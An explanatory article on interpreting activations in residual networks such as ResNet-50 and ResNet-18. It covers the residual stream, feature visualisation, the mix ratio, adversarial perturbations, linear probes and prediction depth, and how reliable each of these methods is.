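# Interpreting feature maps as they pass through residual networks

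## Residual networks, feature maps and perturbed inputs

A residual network is a neural network in which each block computes a correction to its input and adds the correction to that input. Kaiming He and three colleagues at Microsoft Research introduced the design for image classification in December 2015, under the name ResNet, and the transformer networks behind today's language models use the same kind of addition. The many intermediate numbers that pass from one block to the next are called activations. Researchers record them to learn how the network gets from an image to an answer. Often they run the network on an original image and a slightly altered copy, then look at where the two sets of activations diverge.

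The design solved a problem in training deeper networks. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), He, Zhang and colleagues compared networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Without the additions, the deeper network made more errors than the shallower one (28.54% against 27.94%). It also did worse on its own training images, so overfitting could not be the reason. With the additions, the deeper network made fewer errors (25.03% against 27.88%). They argued that extra layers should at worst pass their input along unchanged, and that training can push a correction to zero more easily than it can make nonlinear layers copy their input exactly.

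### From an image to a stack of feature maps

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolution slides a small window of learned weights, called a filter or kernel, across these grids. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values under the window and sums the products, so the result is high where the patch resembles the filter's pattern. The network then usually rescales the results (batch normalization) and applies a ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero.

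Each resulting number is an activation. One filter's output across all positions is a channel, and the channel's grid of values for a particular image is its feature map. A layer with 64 filters produces 64 feature maps, and every filter in the next layer spans all 64.

ResNet-50, a common 50-layer version, takes an image of 224 × 224 pixels. Its first layer has 64 filters, each 7 × 7 pixels. They move two pixels at a time (a stride of 2), so the first feature maps measure 112 × 112. A pooling step, which keeps the largest value in each small window, halves that to 56 × 56. The last residual block outputs 2,048 maps, each 7 × 7. The network averages each map to a single number, and a last linear layer turns the 2,048 averages into a score for each class.

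The receptive field of an activation is the region of the image that can affect it. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width for a chain of $L$ layers with kernel widths $k_l$ and strides $s_l$:

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

In ResNet-50, the receptive field is 7 pixels wide after the first layer, 11 after the 3 × 3 pooling and 19 after the next 3 × 3 convolution. Where paths of different lengths meet at an addition, the longest path determines the width. In the last feature maps, the width is 483 pixels for ResNet-50 and 1,027 for ResNet-101, so an activation there can depend on every pixel of a 224 × 224 image in both networks.

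In practice, most of the influence on an activation comes from an effective receptive field much smaller than the theoretical one. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured influence by the derivative of an activation with respect to each pixel. Central pixels have many more routes to the activation than outlying ones, so influence falls away from the centre roughly along a bell curve. In a residual network they trained to label street scenes, the theoretical field was 505 pixels wide, while the effective field was about 100 pixels wide before training and almost 150 after. A bright spot in a late feature map therefore indicates a neighbourhood of the image only loosely, since pixels well outside it may also have contributed.

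### The block update and the stages

In the original ResNet, block $k$ receives the feature maps $x_k$ and passes on

$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(x_k + F_k(x_k)\big)$$

Here $F_k$ is the residual branch, the part of the block that computes the correction. In the smaller networks it has two 3 × 3 convolutions. In ResNet-50 and larger versions it has three convolutions: a 1 × 1 that reduces the number of channels, a 3 × 3, and another 1 × 1 that restores it. The input $x_k$ reaches the addition through the skip connection, which bypasses the branch. The running result of these additions is called the residual stream.

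The addition works channel by channel and position by position. At a given row and column, channel 12 receives only the branch's value for channel 12 at that position, so it makes sense to follow a channel from block to block.

That only works while the maps keep their size. ResNet-50 has 16 blocks in four stages, and all the blocks of a stage put out maps of one size:

| Stage | Blocks | Map size | Channels |
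|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 56 × 56 | 256 |
| 2 | 4 | 28 × 28 | 512 |
| 3 | 6 | 14 × 14 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 × 7 | 2,048 |

The first block of each later stage halves the height and width and doubles the channels, so its skip connection can't be a plain copy. For the ImageNet networks of 50 layers and more, He and colleagues made it a learned projection, a 1 × 1 convolution with a stride of 2. Each new channel is a weighted mixture of all the old ones, sampled at every second row and column, so channel 12 after the projection doesn't specifically correspond to channel 12 before it. The very first block of ResNet-50 also has a projection, which widens 64 channels to 256 without shrinking the maps. In their smaller networks for CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 images in ten classes, the skip connection has no learned weights. It still takes every second row and column, but it copies the old channels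 and fills the new ones with zeros.

### When the stream is an exact sum

About three months after the first paper, in March 2016, the same group changed the order of operations. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, moved the normalization and the ReLU to the start of the branch and left nothing after the addition. This is the pre-activation form:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + F_k(x_k)$$

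Substituting the rule into itself gives, for any later block $L$ and earlier block $l$ of the same stage,

$$x_L = x_l + \sum_{i=l}^{L-1} F_i(x_i)$$

The stream at any point equals the stream at an earlier point plus all the corrections in between. This equation holds only within a stage, because the projection at the boundary remixes what has accumulated. Each correction depends on the earlier ones, since its branch takes as input a stream that already contains them. Unfolding that dependence leads to the view of a residual network as a collection of many paths, proposed in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016). Other researchers interpret the same sum as the gradual refinement of one estimate.

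The original form has no such guarantee, because the ReLU after each addition sets negative sums to 0. For example, suppose an activation starts at 0.8 and the first block's correction is −0.3, which leaves 0.5. The second block's correction is −0.9, so the sum is −0.4 and the ReLU sets it to 0. If a third block adds 0.6, the stream holds 0.6, even though the starting value and the three corrections add up to 0.2. A pre-activation network with the same corrections would have kept the −0.4 and would hold 0.2.

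So a skip connection does not guarantee that content survives. He and colleagues wrote in 2015 that with their skip connections "all information is always passed through", in contrast to earlier designs with gates that could close. This is true up to the addition, but a large enough negative correction can then wipe out what the skip connection delivered, at least in that channel and position. Other channels may still carry the same content. The same loss can occur in pre-activation networks, where adding a correction of −0.5 to an activation of 0.5 leaves zero.

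The cut-off occurs more often in very deep networks. The stream entering a block of the original form is never negative, so only a strongly negative correction can push the sum below zero. When He and colleagues monitored a 164-layer network, they found that after some training the sums were more often above zero, where the ReLU leaves them unchanged. The cut-off was more frequent with about 1,000 layers. The change of form also improved accuracy most at that depth, reducing the error of a 1,001-layer network on CIFAR-10 from 7.61% to 4.92%. For an original-form network of ordinary depth, the running sum is a fair approximation. It is still worth checking, and counting how many sums fall below zero is an easy way to do so.

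### Three places to record

A researcher studying the activations of a residual block has to choose where to record them. *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (Longon, 2025) distinguishes three points: the block's input as the skip connection delivers it to the addition, the branch output just before the addition, and the block's output after the addition and the ReLU.

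Maps of the block input, branch output and block output can look quite different. In the second block of the example above, the input is 0.5, the branch output is −0.9 and the block output is 0. A map of the branch output would show strong activity at that spot, while a map of the block output would show none. The branch output also takes both signs, whereas the other two, in the original form, are never negative, so a colour scale that suits one of them will misrepresent another.

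Longon found that in some channels in the middle layers of an 18-layer ResNet, the block input responds best to a small version of a pattern, such as a spotted texture, while the branch output responds best to a larger version. The block output responds to both. Recording only the block output would show that the channel tolerates changes in size, but not how that tolerance arises. Even in the two blocks where such channels were most common, only about 18% of each block's channels met Longon's criteria.

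Another reason to look at the branch separately is that its correction can be small enough to leave the stream looking much the same before and after a block, even if the correction matters a good deal to the answer. On CIFAR-10, He and colleagues found that layer outputs inside the branches generally varied less than those of comparable networks without skip connections, and less again in deeper residual networks.

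In pre-activation networks, the residual stream holds negative values, but each branch first normalizes and rectifies its input. A map of the raw stream therefore differs from a map of what the next convolution receives, so the analyst also has to choose which one to examine.

### The same scheme in transformers

A transformer language model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each, where an image network keeps a grid. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe each layer as making two additions to this list. The first is the output of an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and the second is the output of a feed-forward step, which works on each token separately. No ReLU follows either addition, so the list, called the residual stream, is the sum of the initial token embedding and everything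 the layers have added, much as in a pre-activation ResNet. The transformer has no stages, and the sum runs through the whole network. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) observe that information in the stream persists unless a later layer deletes it. They also saw hints that some units delete information by adding the negative of what an earlier layer added.

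### Clean and perturbed inputs

A clean input is an original image $x$, and a perturbed input is a slightly altered copy, $x + \delta$. In *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems*, Rothauge, Hu and colleagues (2019) call the difference between their activations at a given layer the propagated perturbation. It can grow, shrink or vanish from layer to layer. For example, an activation might be 0.8 for the clean image and 0.7 for the perturbed one. If both receive the corrections −0.3 and −0.9, the activation ends at 0 in both cases in the original form of the network, so the difference vanishes from that activation.

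The effect of $\delta$ depends on how the researcher chooses it. Random noise is chosen without reference to the network, while an adversarial perturbation is a small change chosen to make the network give a wrong answer. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple explanation of why the two behave so differently. Suppose a unit takes a weighted sum of $n$ input values, and each value can change by at most $\epsilon$. If every value changes by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute value of the weights. If the changes are instead random noise that averages zero, the expected shift is zero.

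For example, a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values. If each weight has size 0.01 and each value changes by 0.007, the weighted sum shifts by about 10.5 when the changes align with the weights, but typically by only about 0.03 when their signs are random. A fair comparison of the two kinds of perturbation therefore has to hold their size fixed, so Rothauge and colleagues scaled their random noise to the magnitude of their adversarial perturbations.

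Three attacks recur in studies of feature maps:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, changes every input value by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the network's error, $\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)$, where $J$ is the training loss; its purpose is speed, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) warns against taking its output for the smallest perturbation that works.
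- Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind from random starting points and after each one brings the image back within the allowed range, which according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) makes it much more effective than FGSM.
- The one-pixel attack of Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, changes the colour of a single pixel by any amount, and finds the pixel by an evolutionary search that needs only the network's output probabilities.

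FGSM and PGD keep a perturbation small by limiting how far each value may move, though they can change every value. The one-pixel attack instead limits the number of pixels changed, but not how much they change. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) points out that a network that withstands one kind of attack may fail against the other. A one-pixel change enters the first feature maps as a local spot, while a gradient-sign change is spread across them from the start.

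### Presence, change and dependence

Suppose a network's score for "dog" is twice activation $a$, and activation $b$ has zero weight in the score. Suppose also that $b$ is high whenever the picture contains grass. For a clean image, $a$ is 0.5 and $b$ is 0.2. For the perturbed copy, $a$ is still 0.5 but $b$ is 0.9.

Recordings of $b$ reveal information about grass, but the dog score does not depend on that information. The perturbation changes $b$ a great deal, so a map of differences would show a large change there, yet the score is 1.0 for both images. The same map would show no change at $a$, even though the score depends entirely on $a$ and falls to zero when $a$ is set to zero.

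Real networks are rarely this simple, but the three properties don't always occur together in them either, and each needs its own kind of evidence. Pictures of feature maps and simple classifiers fitted to activations (probes) give evidence about what is present. Subtracting the clean activations from the perturbed ones measures what changes. To find out what the output depends on, a researcher has to alter the activation itself, run the rest of the network and check whether the output changes.

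## Pictures of what channels respond to

Pictures give the most direct evidence about what a channel carries. Researchers get them by drawing the channel's map for one image, collecting the photographs that activate the channel most, or computing an artificial image that activates it strongly.

### Raw maps, top images and optimised images

A raw map is the feature map drawn as a small greyscale image, brighter where the activation is higher. In the last stage of ResNet-50 it has only 7 × 7 cells, so analysts usually enlarge it and lay it over the input photograph. The map shows where the channel was active on that photograph and little else. If it is bright over a dog's ear, the channel may respond to ears, to fur or to any dark curve.

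A bright area may also have no effect on a later unit's activation. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) studied a unit in ResNet-50 that detects ears, along with two channels from an earlier block. One channel was bright on the ears and the other on the background. When they traced the unit's activation back through the network, they found that only the ear contributed to it.

To find a channel's top images, researchers run the network on a large collection of photographs, rank them by the channel's activation and show the first few, often cropped to the receptive field. A common theme in these images suggests what the channel responds to. But things that occur together in photographs are hard to separate this way. A channel that responds to grass could have much the same top images as one that responds to grazing animals.

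Feature visualisation tries to separate them by building an image from scratch. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert set out the method in *Feature Visualization* (2017). The procedure starts from random noise, computes how each pixel affects the chosen activation, shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats. In one common form it looks for

$$\hat X = \arg\max_X \big[a(X) - \lambda R(X)\big]$$

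where $a$ is the activation at one position or the channel's average over all positions, $R$ is a penalty on unnatural images and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

Without constraints, optimizing an image to activate a channel produces fine, meaningless patterns to which the network still responds strongly. Olah and colleagues consider these patterns closely related to adversarial perturbations. Blurring the image at each step suppresses them, along with some genuine edges. Another method shifts, rotates or rescales the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the channel after small movements build up. Generating the image with a separate model trained on real images gives the most realistic results, but makes it unclear which details come from the network under study and which from the generator.

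### An early look across the blocks of a stage

In *Visualizing Residual Networks*, a 2017 course project at Berkeley, Chu, Yang and Tadinada applied the top-image method to a pretrained 50-layer ResNet. After each block, they took the nine ImageNet validation images that activated a channel most and made a second picture of each by guided backpropagation. This technique starts from one activation, sets all others in the layer to zero and passes the signal back to the pixels. Along the way, it drops negative signals and any signal through a unit that was inactive on the forward pass. The resulting picture highlights the details that supported the activation.

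Within a stage, some channels became more selective from one block to the next. In the last stage, seven of the top nine images for channel 7 showed men in suits after the first block, and all nine did after the third. The guided backpropagation pictures centred on the suit collars, which is evidence against the idea that the channel responds to weddings. In the first stage, channel 150 went from responding to slightly curved dark lines to responding to loops and tighter curves. Channel 79 stayed much the same throughout. Channel 210 had no recognisable theme after the first block but responded to parallel lines after the second and third.

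Chu and colleagues chose those channels at random but hand-picked the two most striking examples. Channel 400, in the second stage, first responded to a spot of light and later to one with particular surroundings. Channel 1660, in the last stage, had one image of a tandem bicycle among its top nine after the first block, six after the second and all nine after the third.

They concluded that skip connections make layers refine features, an early visual version of the idea of iterative refinement. The evidence is thin. They judged the pictures by eye, and they wrote that all four random channels in the last stage showed refinement but described one of them, a mosaic detector, as having little. The pictures also show only a channel's top nine images from a validation set of 50,000. Those nine can all change if the channel's response to tandems rises just enough to exceed its response to other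 things, even if the rest of its behaviour stays the same.

Pictures made by tracing signals back to the pixels can also be fragile. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that, for several gradient-based methods related to guided backpropagation, a tiny, deliberately chosen change to the input image can drastically alter the picture while barely changing the prediction. It is therefore risky to compare such pictures for a clean and a perturbed input.

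### Skipping, overwriting and mixing

Longon (2024), in *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, replaced visual judgement with a numerical measure. ResNet-18 has two blocks in each of its four stages. Longon labels each block by its stage and then its position, counting positions from zero, so block 2.1 is the second block of stage 2. The study covers every block except 1.0, where optimising an image for the block's input often failed.

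For each channel in a block, Longon optimised one image for the block input, $\hat X_I$, and another for the branch output, $\hat X_B$, in each case for the unit at the centre of the map. The mix ratio compares how strongly the block output $O$ responds to the two:

$$M = \frac{O(\hat X_I)}{O(\hat X_B)}$$

Suppose the output is 6 for the input's image and 5 for the branch's image. Then $M = 6/5 = 1.2$, and the channel is a mixture, since both patterns activate it about equally. If the values are 6 and 1.5, $M$ is 4, and the input's pattern skips through the block while the branch adds little. If they are 1 and 5, $M$ is 0.2, and the branch's pattern has overwritten the input's. Longon capped the ratio at 5 and also assigned 5 where the branch's value was negative.

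Overwriting dominated in all three downsampling blocks (2.0, 3.0 and 4.0), where the "input" is the output of the learned projection. The other blocks had a more even spread, except the last one, 4.1, where every channel had a ratio below 0.25. Longon did not establish why. In the pictures for 4.1, the input and branch features looked alike even in the channels closest to a mixture, so the input's version may be redundant at that point in the network.

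A low ratio can arise because the branch cancels the input's pattern or because it adds a much stronger pattern of its own. Suppose the input's image produces 6 in the input and 0 in the branch, while the branch's image produces 1 and 4. The outputs are 6 and 5, as before. If the branch instead responds to the input's image with −5, that output drops to 1 and $M$ drops to 0.2. If that response stays at 0 but the branch responds to its own image with 29, the outputs are 6 and 30. $M$ is again 0.2, but the input's pattern is still at full strength and is small only relative to the branch's. So "overwriting", as $M$ measures it, doesn't necessarily mean that anything has been erased.

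Longon looked for both mechanisms in blocks 1.1, 2.1 and 3.1. Channels with higher ratios had significantly smaller weights in the branch's last convolution and last normalization, so skipping seems to happen simply because the branch adds little.

The evidence for cancellation is mixed. In many overwriting channels the branch responded negatively to the input's image, and in blocks 2.1 and 3.1 its responses were significantly lower in overwriting channels than in skipping channels. But many skipping channels had negative responses too. Longon also tested whether the branch's activation fell as the input's rose, using photographs that activated the input. Overwriting channels showed this pattern significantly more than skipping channels in block 3.1, but not in 1.1 or 2.1.

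### Small and large versions of the same pattern

The mixtures include the size-tolerant channels, which add together a small and a large version of one pattern. Longon's 2024 study used three criteria to find them. Let $S$ be an operation that crops the middle half of an image (in width and height) and enlarges it to full size, and let $S^{-1}$ shrink an image to half size and fill the border with reflections. A channel passes if

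$$\tfrac{2}{3} < M < \tfrac{3}{2}$$

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(B(\hat X_I)\big) < B\big(S(\hat X_I)\big)$$

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(I(\hat X_B)\big) < I\big(S^{-1}(\hat X_B)\big)$$

where $I$ and $B$ are the activations of the block input and the branch output. The first condition requires the block output to respond about equally to both images. The second requires that enlarging the input's image makes it activate the branch more, and the third that shrinking the branch's image makes it activate the input more. The ReLU prevents a channel from passing merely because a negative response became less negative.

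Some channels passed in blocks 1.1, 2.0, 2.1 and 3.1, but none passed in 3.0, 4.0 or 4.1. Overwriting was not the main reason that these three blocks had none. Without the condition on $M$, only a few channels qualified in 4.0 and 4.1, where receptive fields are close to the size of the image and leave little room for a pattern to appear at two sizes. More qualified in 3.0, but still far fewer than in the neighbouring blocks.

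Longon warned that the criteria are "certainly insufficient" and probably let through false positives. As a check, Longon applied all three criteria again, using each channel's top nine photographs instead of the optimised images. Only 23 channels in the network passed both versions.

Longon's 2025 paper dropped only the third criterion. The table compares that paper's counts with the 2024 counts of channels that passed the double check.

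| Block | 2024: three criteria, optimised images and photographs | 2025: two criteria, optimised images only |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 | 6 of 64 |
| 2.0 | 4 | 2 of 128 |
| 2.1 | 9 | 23 of 128 |
| 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.1 | 9 | 46 of 256 |
| 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4.1 | 0 | 0 |

The 2025 count for block 2.0 should be at least 4, because any channel that meets three conditions also meets two of them, but it is 2. Longon notes that results can vary because feature visualisation involves chance, which probably explains the discrepancy. Both studies find that such channels cluster in 2.1 and 3.1, but it is much less certain whether any particular channel is one of them.

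The more important addition in 2025 is a test of behaviour. If these channels help the network recognise objects at different sizes, disabling them should reduce accuracy most when the objects change size. Longon disabled all the passing channels in block 2.1 or 3.1 by fixing each at its average value, then compared the network's accuracy with its accuracy when the same number of other channels, chosen at random, were disabled. The random selection was repeated ten times. The test images were either unchanged or enlarged by cropping away 10% to 50% of their width and height.

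Some channels might matter more for recognition in general, regardless of object size. For block 2.1, Longon therefore kept only random sets that lowered accuracy on unchanged images more than the passing channels did. Such sets were rare in block 3.1, so Longon also accepted sets that left accuracy up to 1% higher than the passing channels did.

Disabling the passing channels did more relative damage on enlarged images than on unchanged ones, at every degree of enlargement. The effect was small but consistent in both blocks, so the evidence does not rest only on suggestive pictures. The test does not fully isolate size, though, because cropping also removes an object's surroundings and sometimes parts of the object.

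### Why the same channel number can stand for different features

Within a stage, the addition pairs channel 38 of one block with channel 38 of the next, but the two need not respond to the same thing. In block 1.1 of ResNet-18, Longon's example of a skipping channel is channel 25, which carries the same feature before and after the block. Channel 38 is an overwriting channel, which represents one feature before the block and a different one after it. Channel 19 keeps its first feature and gains a second.

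An analyst who follows channel 38 through the network, perhaps to see where a perturbation changes it, may be comparing unrelated features. It helps to check which images activate the channel most strongly at each block before interpreting the trend.

Channels don't align this way between stages, so Chu and colleagues did not compare them across the boundaries. In some preliminary exploration, they found that a feature at the end of one stage usually had several counterparts at the start of the next, which shared some of its top images and then became less alike. They also tried to match units in successive layers of AlexNet, an older network without skip connections, by their top images. Few units shared more than one image. This fits the view that when a channel stays recognisable from block to block, the skip connection is the reason.

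### How well people can predict a channel from its pictures

If a set of pictures explains a channel, a person who studies them should be able to predict how the channel will respond to a new image. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this on Inception V1, an image classifier without a residual stream. Participants studied pictures for a channel and then chose which of two new photographs activated the channel strongly. They were right 82% of the time after studying optimised images and 92% after studying top photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They did only slightly better on channels hand-picked for their clear pictures than on random ones, and the difference was not significant.

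These scores overstate how well the method works, because the two photographs came from the extreme ends of the channel's range. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran the same kind of test on nine networks and got scores of about 80% with top photographs. For ResNet-50 and one other network, they then made the test slightly harder by drawing the new photographs from around the 99th percentile of activations instead of the very top. Scores fell sharply with top photographs, and nearly to chance with optimised images. Participants had evidently learned what images at the channel's extremes looked like, but much less about how it behaved on images that still activated it more than almost all others did.

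Even the scores on the easy version of the test are partly an artefact. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the test for ResNet-50 but replaced the top photographs with ones from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the channel. Participants still scored 60%. They could use the reference pictures that activate the channel least to rule out an answer without knowing what the channel responds to. The 83% that Zimmermann and colleagues reported for ResNet-50 is therefore only 23 points above its real baseline.

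Colin and colleagues tested six vision transformers with a stricter task, in which people click where they expect the response in a new image, or describe the feature in their own words. People described DINOv2's features with the most confidence, but DINOv2 ranked last both for how well people predicted the location and for how well their descriptions agreed. People's confidence in a channel's label is therefore poor evidence that the label is right.

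Middling activations can also matter in practice. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) shows a case where a classifier had learned a known bias that was apparent in images with middling activations but not in the top images. An easy remedy is to show images sampled from several activation levels beside the top nine.

### Channels that respond to unrelated things

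Some channels, called polysemantic, respond to several unrelated subjects. Olah and colleagues found a unit that responds to cats' faces, foxes' faces and car bodies. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) describes a channel that responds to both digital clocks and cauliflower. An optimised image of such a channel may show only one of its subjects, or blend them into something unrecognisable. The nine images that activate the channel most can also miss a subject if another produces slightly higher activations.

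One response is to optimise several images at once and reward them for differing from each other, which is how Olah and colleagues revealed the cats, foxes and cars. The reward can also introduce details unrelated to the unit. Another response is to stop studying single channels. Colin and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations in terms of a much larger set of features. Only a few of these features are active at once, and the hope is that each has one meaning.

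Polysemantic channels can make comparisons of clean and perturbed inputs misleading. Suppose perturbing a photograph of a street raises the activation of a channel that responds to both cats and cars. If the channel's top images show mostly cats, they would suggest that the network now detects a cat, when the channel may be responding more strongly to a car.

### Whether optimised images can be trusted

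*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) examines whether an optimised image has to reflect how a unit responds to ordinary photographs. It first shows that someone with access to the weights can make the two unrelated. The researchers added a component to each unit in one layer of a ResNet-50. This component stays at zero for natural images and switches on only at the much higher activations that optimised images reach. All 512 units then produced nearly the same picture, and the network's accuracy did not change.

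Few researchers need to worry about sabotage, so the group also tested an unmodified network, Inception V1. For each class, they optimised an image for the output unit and compared the activations the image caused in every layer with those caused by real photographs of the class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The score was near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network, where the activations for an optimised cat image were no more like those for cat photographs than those for photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas. The score rose only in the last third.

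This result covers output units in one network without skip connections, and one method of making the images. It is still relevant to Longon's work because the mix ratio depends entirely on how a block responds to optimised images, and the block may respond differently to photographs. The 23 channels that also passed with photographs are therefore better supported than the larger counts.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a general limit on predicting a unit's activation from the images that minimize and maximize it. Suppose the activation ranges from 0 to 10, and an analyst knows the exact images that produce 0 and 10. Guessing 5 for every new image is never wrong by more than 5. If the analyst knows nothing else except that the unit belongs to a neural network, no method of prediction from those two images can guarantee a smaller worst-case error, because another unit with the same two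 extremes can behave quite differently in between. The analyst can't even be sure whether a new image's activation will be nearer the top or the bottom of the range.

The theorem concerns worst-case guarantees, and trained networks are not worst cases. Borowski's participants did learn something from optimised images, at least about extreme responses. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using these images to suggest what a unit might do, but not to confirm it. They also advise combining them with photographs from the dataset, though they note that other researchers have found ways to manipulate which photographs activate a unit most.

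Later work has tried to make the pictures more faithful. Görgün and colleagues adjusted the image until the spread of activations in each channel of several layers matched that of real reference images, rather than maximising one activation. When they fed pictures of output classes back into ResNet-50, the network assigned 99.9% of the new pictures to the intended class, against 21% of the standard optimised images. The 99.9% figure is high partly because the method copies the activations of real members of the class. In a more independent test, a separate model, CLIP, recognised 67% of the new pictures and 7% of the standard ones.

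This approach avoids the odd, repetitive patterns that come from maximizing an activation. For a channel in the middle of the network, however, the reference images are patches cropped from photographs that activate it strongly, so the resulting picture also lacks whatever those images leave out.

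## Predictions and images recovered from intermediate layers

A picture of a channel shows what one filter responds to, but the network's prediction depends on whole layers. Researchers therefore also record all the activations at a layer and use them to try to recover information such as the image's class, the network's final prediction or the image itself.

### Linear probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used linear probes, simple classifiers that can only add up a layer's weighted activations. The procedure has four steps:

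1. Freeze the trained network, so that fitting the probe can't change it.
2. Run labelled images through the network and record the activations $h_k$ at layer $k$.
3. Fit a classifier $\mathrm{softmax}(W h_k + b)$ that predicts the labels. Only the weights $W$ and offsets $b$ change during fitting, and the softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities.
4. Count the probe's errors on new images.

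An early layer can have so many activations that a probe could simply memorise its training images. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Alain and Bengio therefore reduced each feature map to one number. This early experiment gave the following error rates on validation images:

| Stage | Probe error after each block |
|---|---|
| 1 | 94%, 89%, 88% |
| 2 | 87%, 82%, 79%, 76% |
| 3 | 77%, 69%, 67%, 62%, 57%, 51% |
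| 4 | 41%, 39%, 31% |

The error falls at every block except the first of stage 3, where it rises by one point. A probe on the input image had an error of 99%, but that figure means little because pooling left the probe only three numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Later stages also have more channels, which gives their probes more numbers to use. But the extra channels can't explain the whole trend, because the error also falls within each stage, where the number of channels is constant.

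The improvement can't come from new information about the image either. If $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Each layer computes its activations from the layer before, so it can lose information about the image but never add any. What improves is the form of the information. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the image file's raw code. The printout contains at least as much information, but only the photograph would help someone who had to get out of the lion's way.

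A probe can also do well on an untrained layer. Alain and Bengio fitted probes to a small network for recognising handwritten digits before training, when its weights were random, and the error still fell from 8% to 2% across the layers. To credit a probe's accuracy to training, a researcher needs the same measurement on an untrained copy of the network.

### Prediction depth

Probe error is an average over many images. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) looked for the layer at which the answer settles for a single image. They used nearest-neighbour probes, which have no weights to fit. Each probe compares the new image's activations at one layer with those of all the training images and returns the most common label among the 30 closest. In ResNet-18, they placed probes at the input, after the first normalization, after each block's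 addition and after the final softmax.

The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which every probe agrees with the network's final answer:

$$\min\{\,l : c_j = \hat y \ \text{ for all } j \ge l\,\}$$

Here $c_j$ is the class returned by the probe at layer $j$ and $\hat y$ is the class predicted by the network. Suppose a small network has six probes, numbered 0 to 5, and for a photograph of an ostrich they return deer, bird, horse, bird, bird, bird. The network predicts "bird", so the prediction depth is 3. The depth isn't 1, even though the probe at layer 1 returned "bird", because the probe at layer 2 returned "horse". The definition doesn't depend on the true label, so if all six probes and the network had returned "deer", the depth would be 0 despite the wrong prediction.

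Baldock and colleagues trained hundreds of networks of three types on four image collections, each time holding out a different random part of the data. When an image had a low prediction depth, almost all the networks classified it the same way, usually correctly. When the depth was high, the classification often varied with the random seed and the choice of training images. Networks also tended to learn images with low prediction depth earlier in training.

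Images with greater prediction depth also tend to need smaller adversarial perturbations to change the network's answer. Across 25 copies of VGG-16, an older convolutional network without skip connections, an image's average depth had a correlation of −0.69 with the estimated size of the smallest such perturbation and −0.70 with the gap between the two highest class scores. The size estimate relies on treating the network as linear near the image.

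### When later layers spoil a correct answer

If a network settles on its prediction for an image halfway through, the remaining layers don't improve that prediction and may make it worse. Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, call this "overthinking". They attached six classifiers at intervals along each of several convolutional networks, including a 56-layer ResNet. In one version they froze the original network and trained only the new classifiers, and in the other they trained everything together.

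An early classifier was correct for 95% of CIFAR-10 images, so those images did not require the network's full depth. The figure was 81% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 69% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200. A frozen VGG-16 classified 59% of Tiny ImageNet test images correctly, but at least one of the seven answers (six early and one final) was correct for 75%. For 16% of the images, therefore, an early answer was right but the final answer was wrong.

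That count is generous because it gives the network seven attempts at each image, and if the answers alternate between two plausible classes, one of them will often be right. The correct early answers that later layers changed to wrong ones had low confidence, about 0.3 on average, compared with about 0.6 for other correct early answers. Kaya and colleagues tried stopping at the first classifier whose confidence passed a threshold. This raised the accuracy of the frozen VGG-16 from 58.6% to at most 60.4%, and that of the frozen ResNet-56 from 53.9% to 54.0%. Most of the apparent loss is therefore hard to recover without knowing the right answer in advance.

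The same caution applies to a result from Baldock and colleagues. They picked 100 CIFAR-10 images whose prediction depth was high when the images were held out but low when the network had trained on them with their labels. ResNet-18 was right on these images only 25% of the time, while the nearest-neighbour probe at layer 4 was right 98% of the time. Nobody could make that selection for a new, unlabelled image. The result does show that later layers can override a correct early readout quite consistently for a particular kind of image, such as one that resembles two classes.

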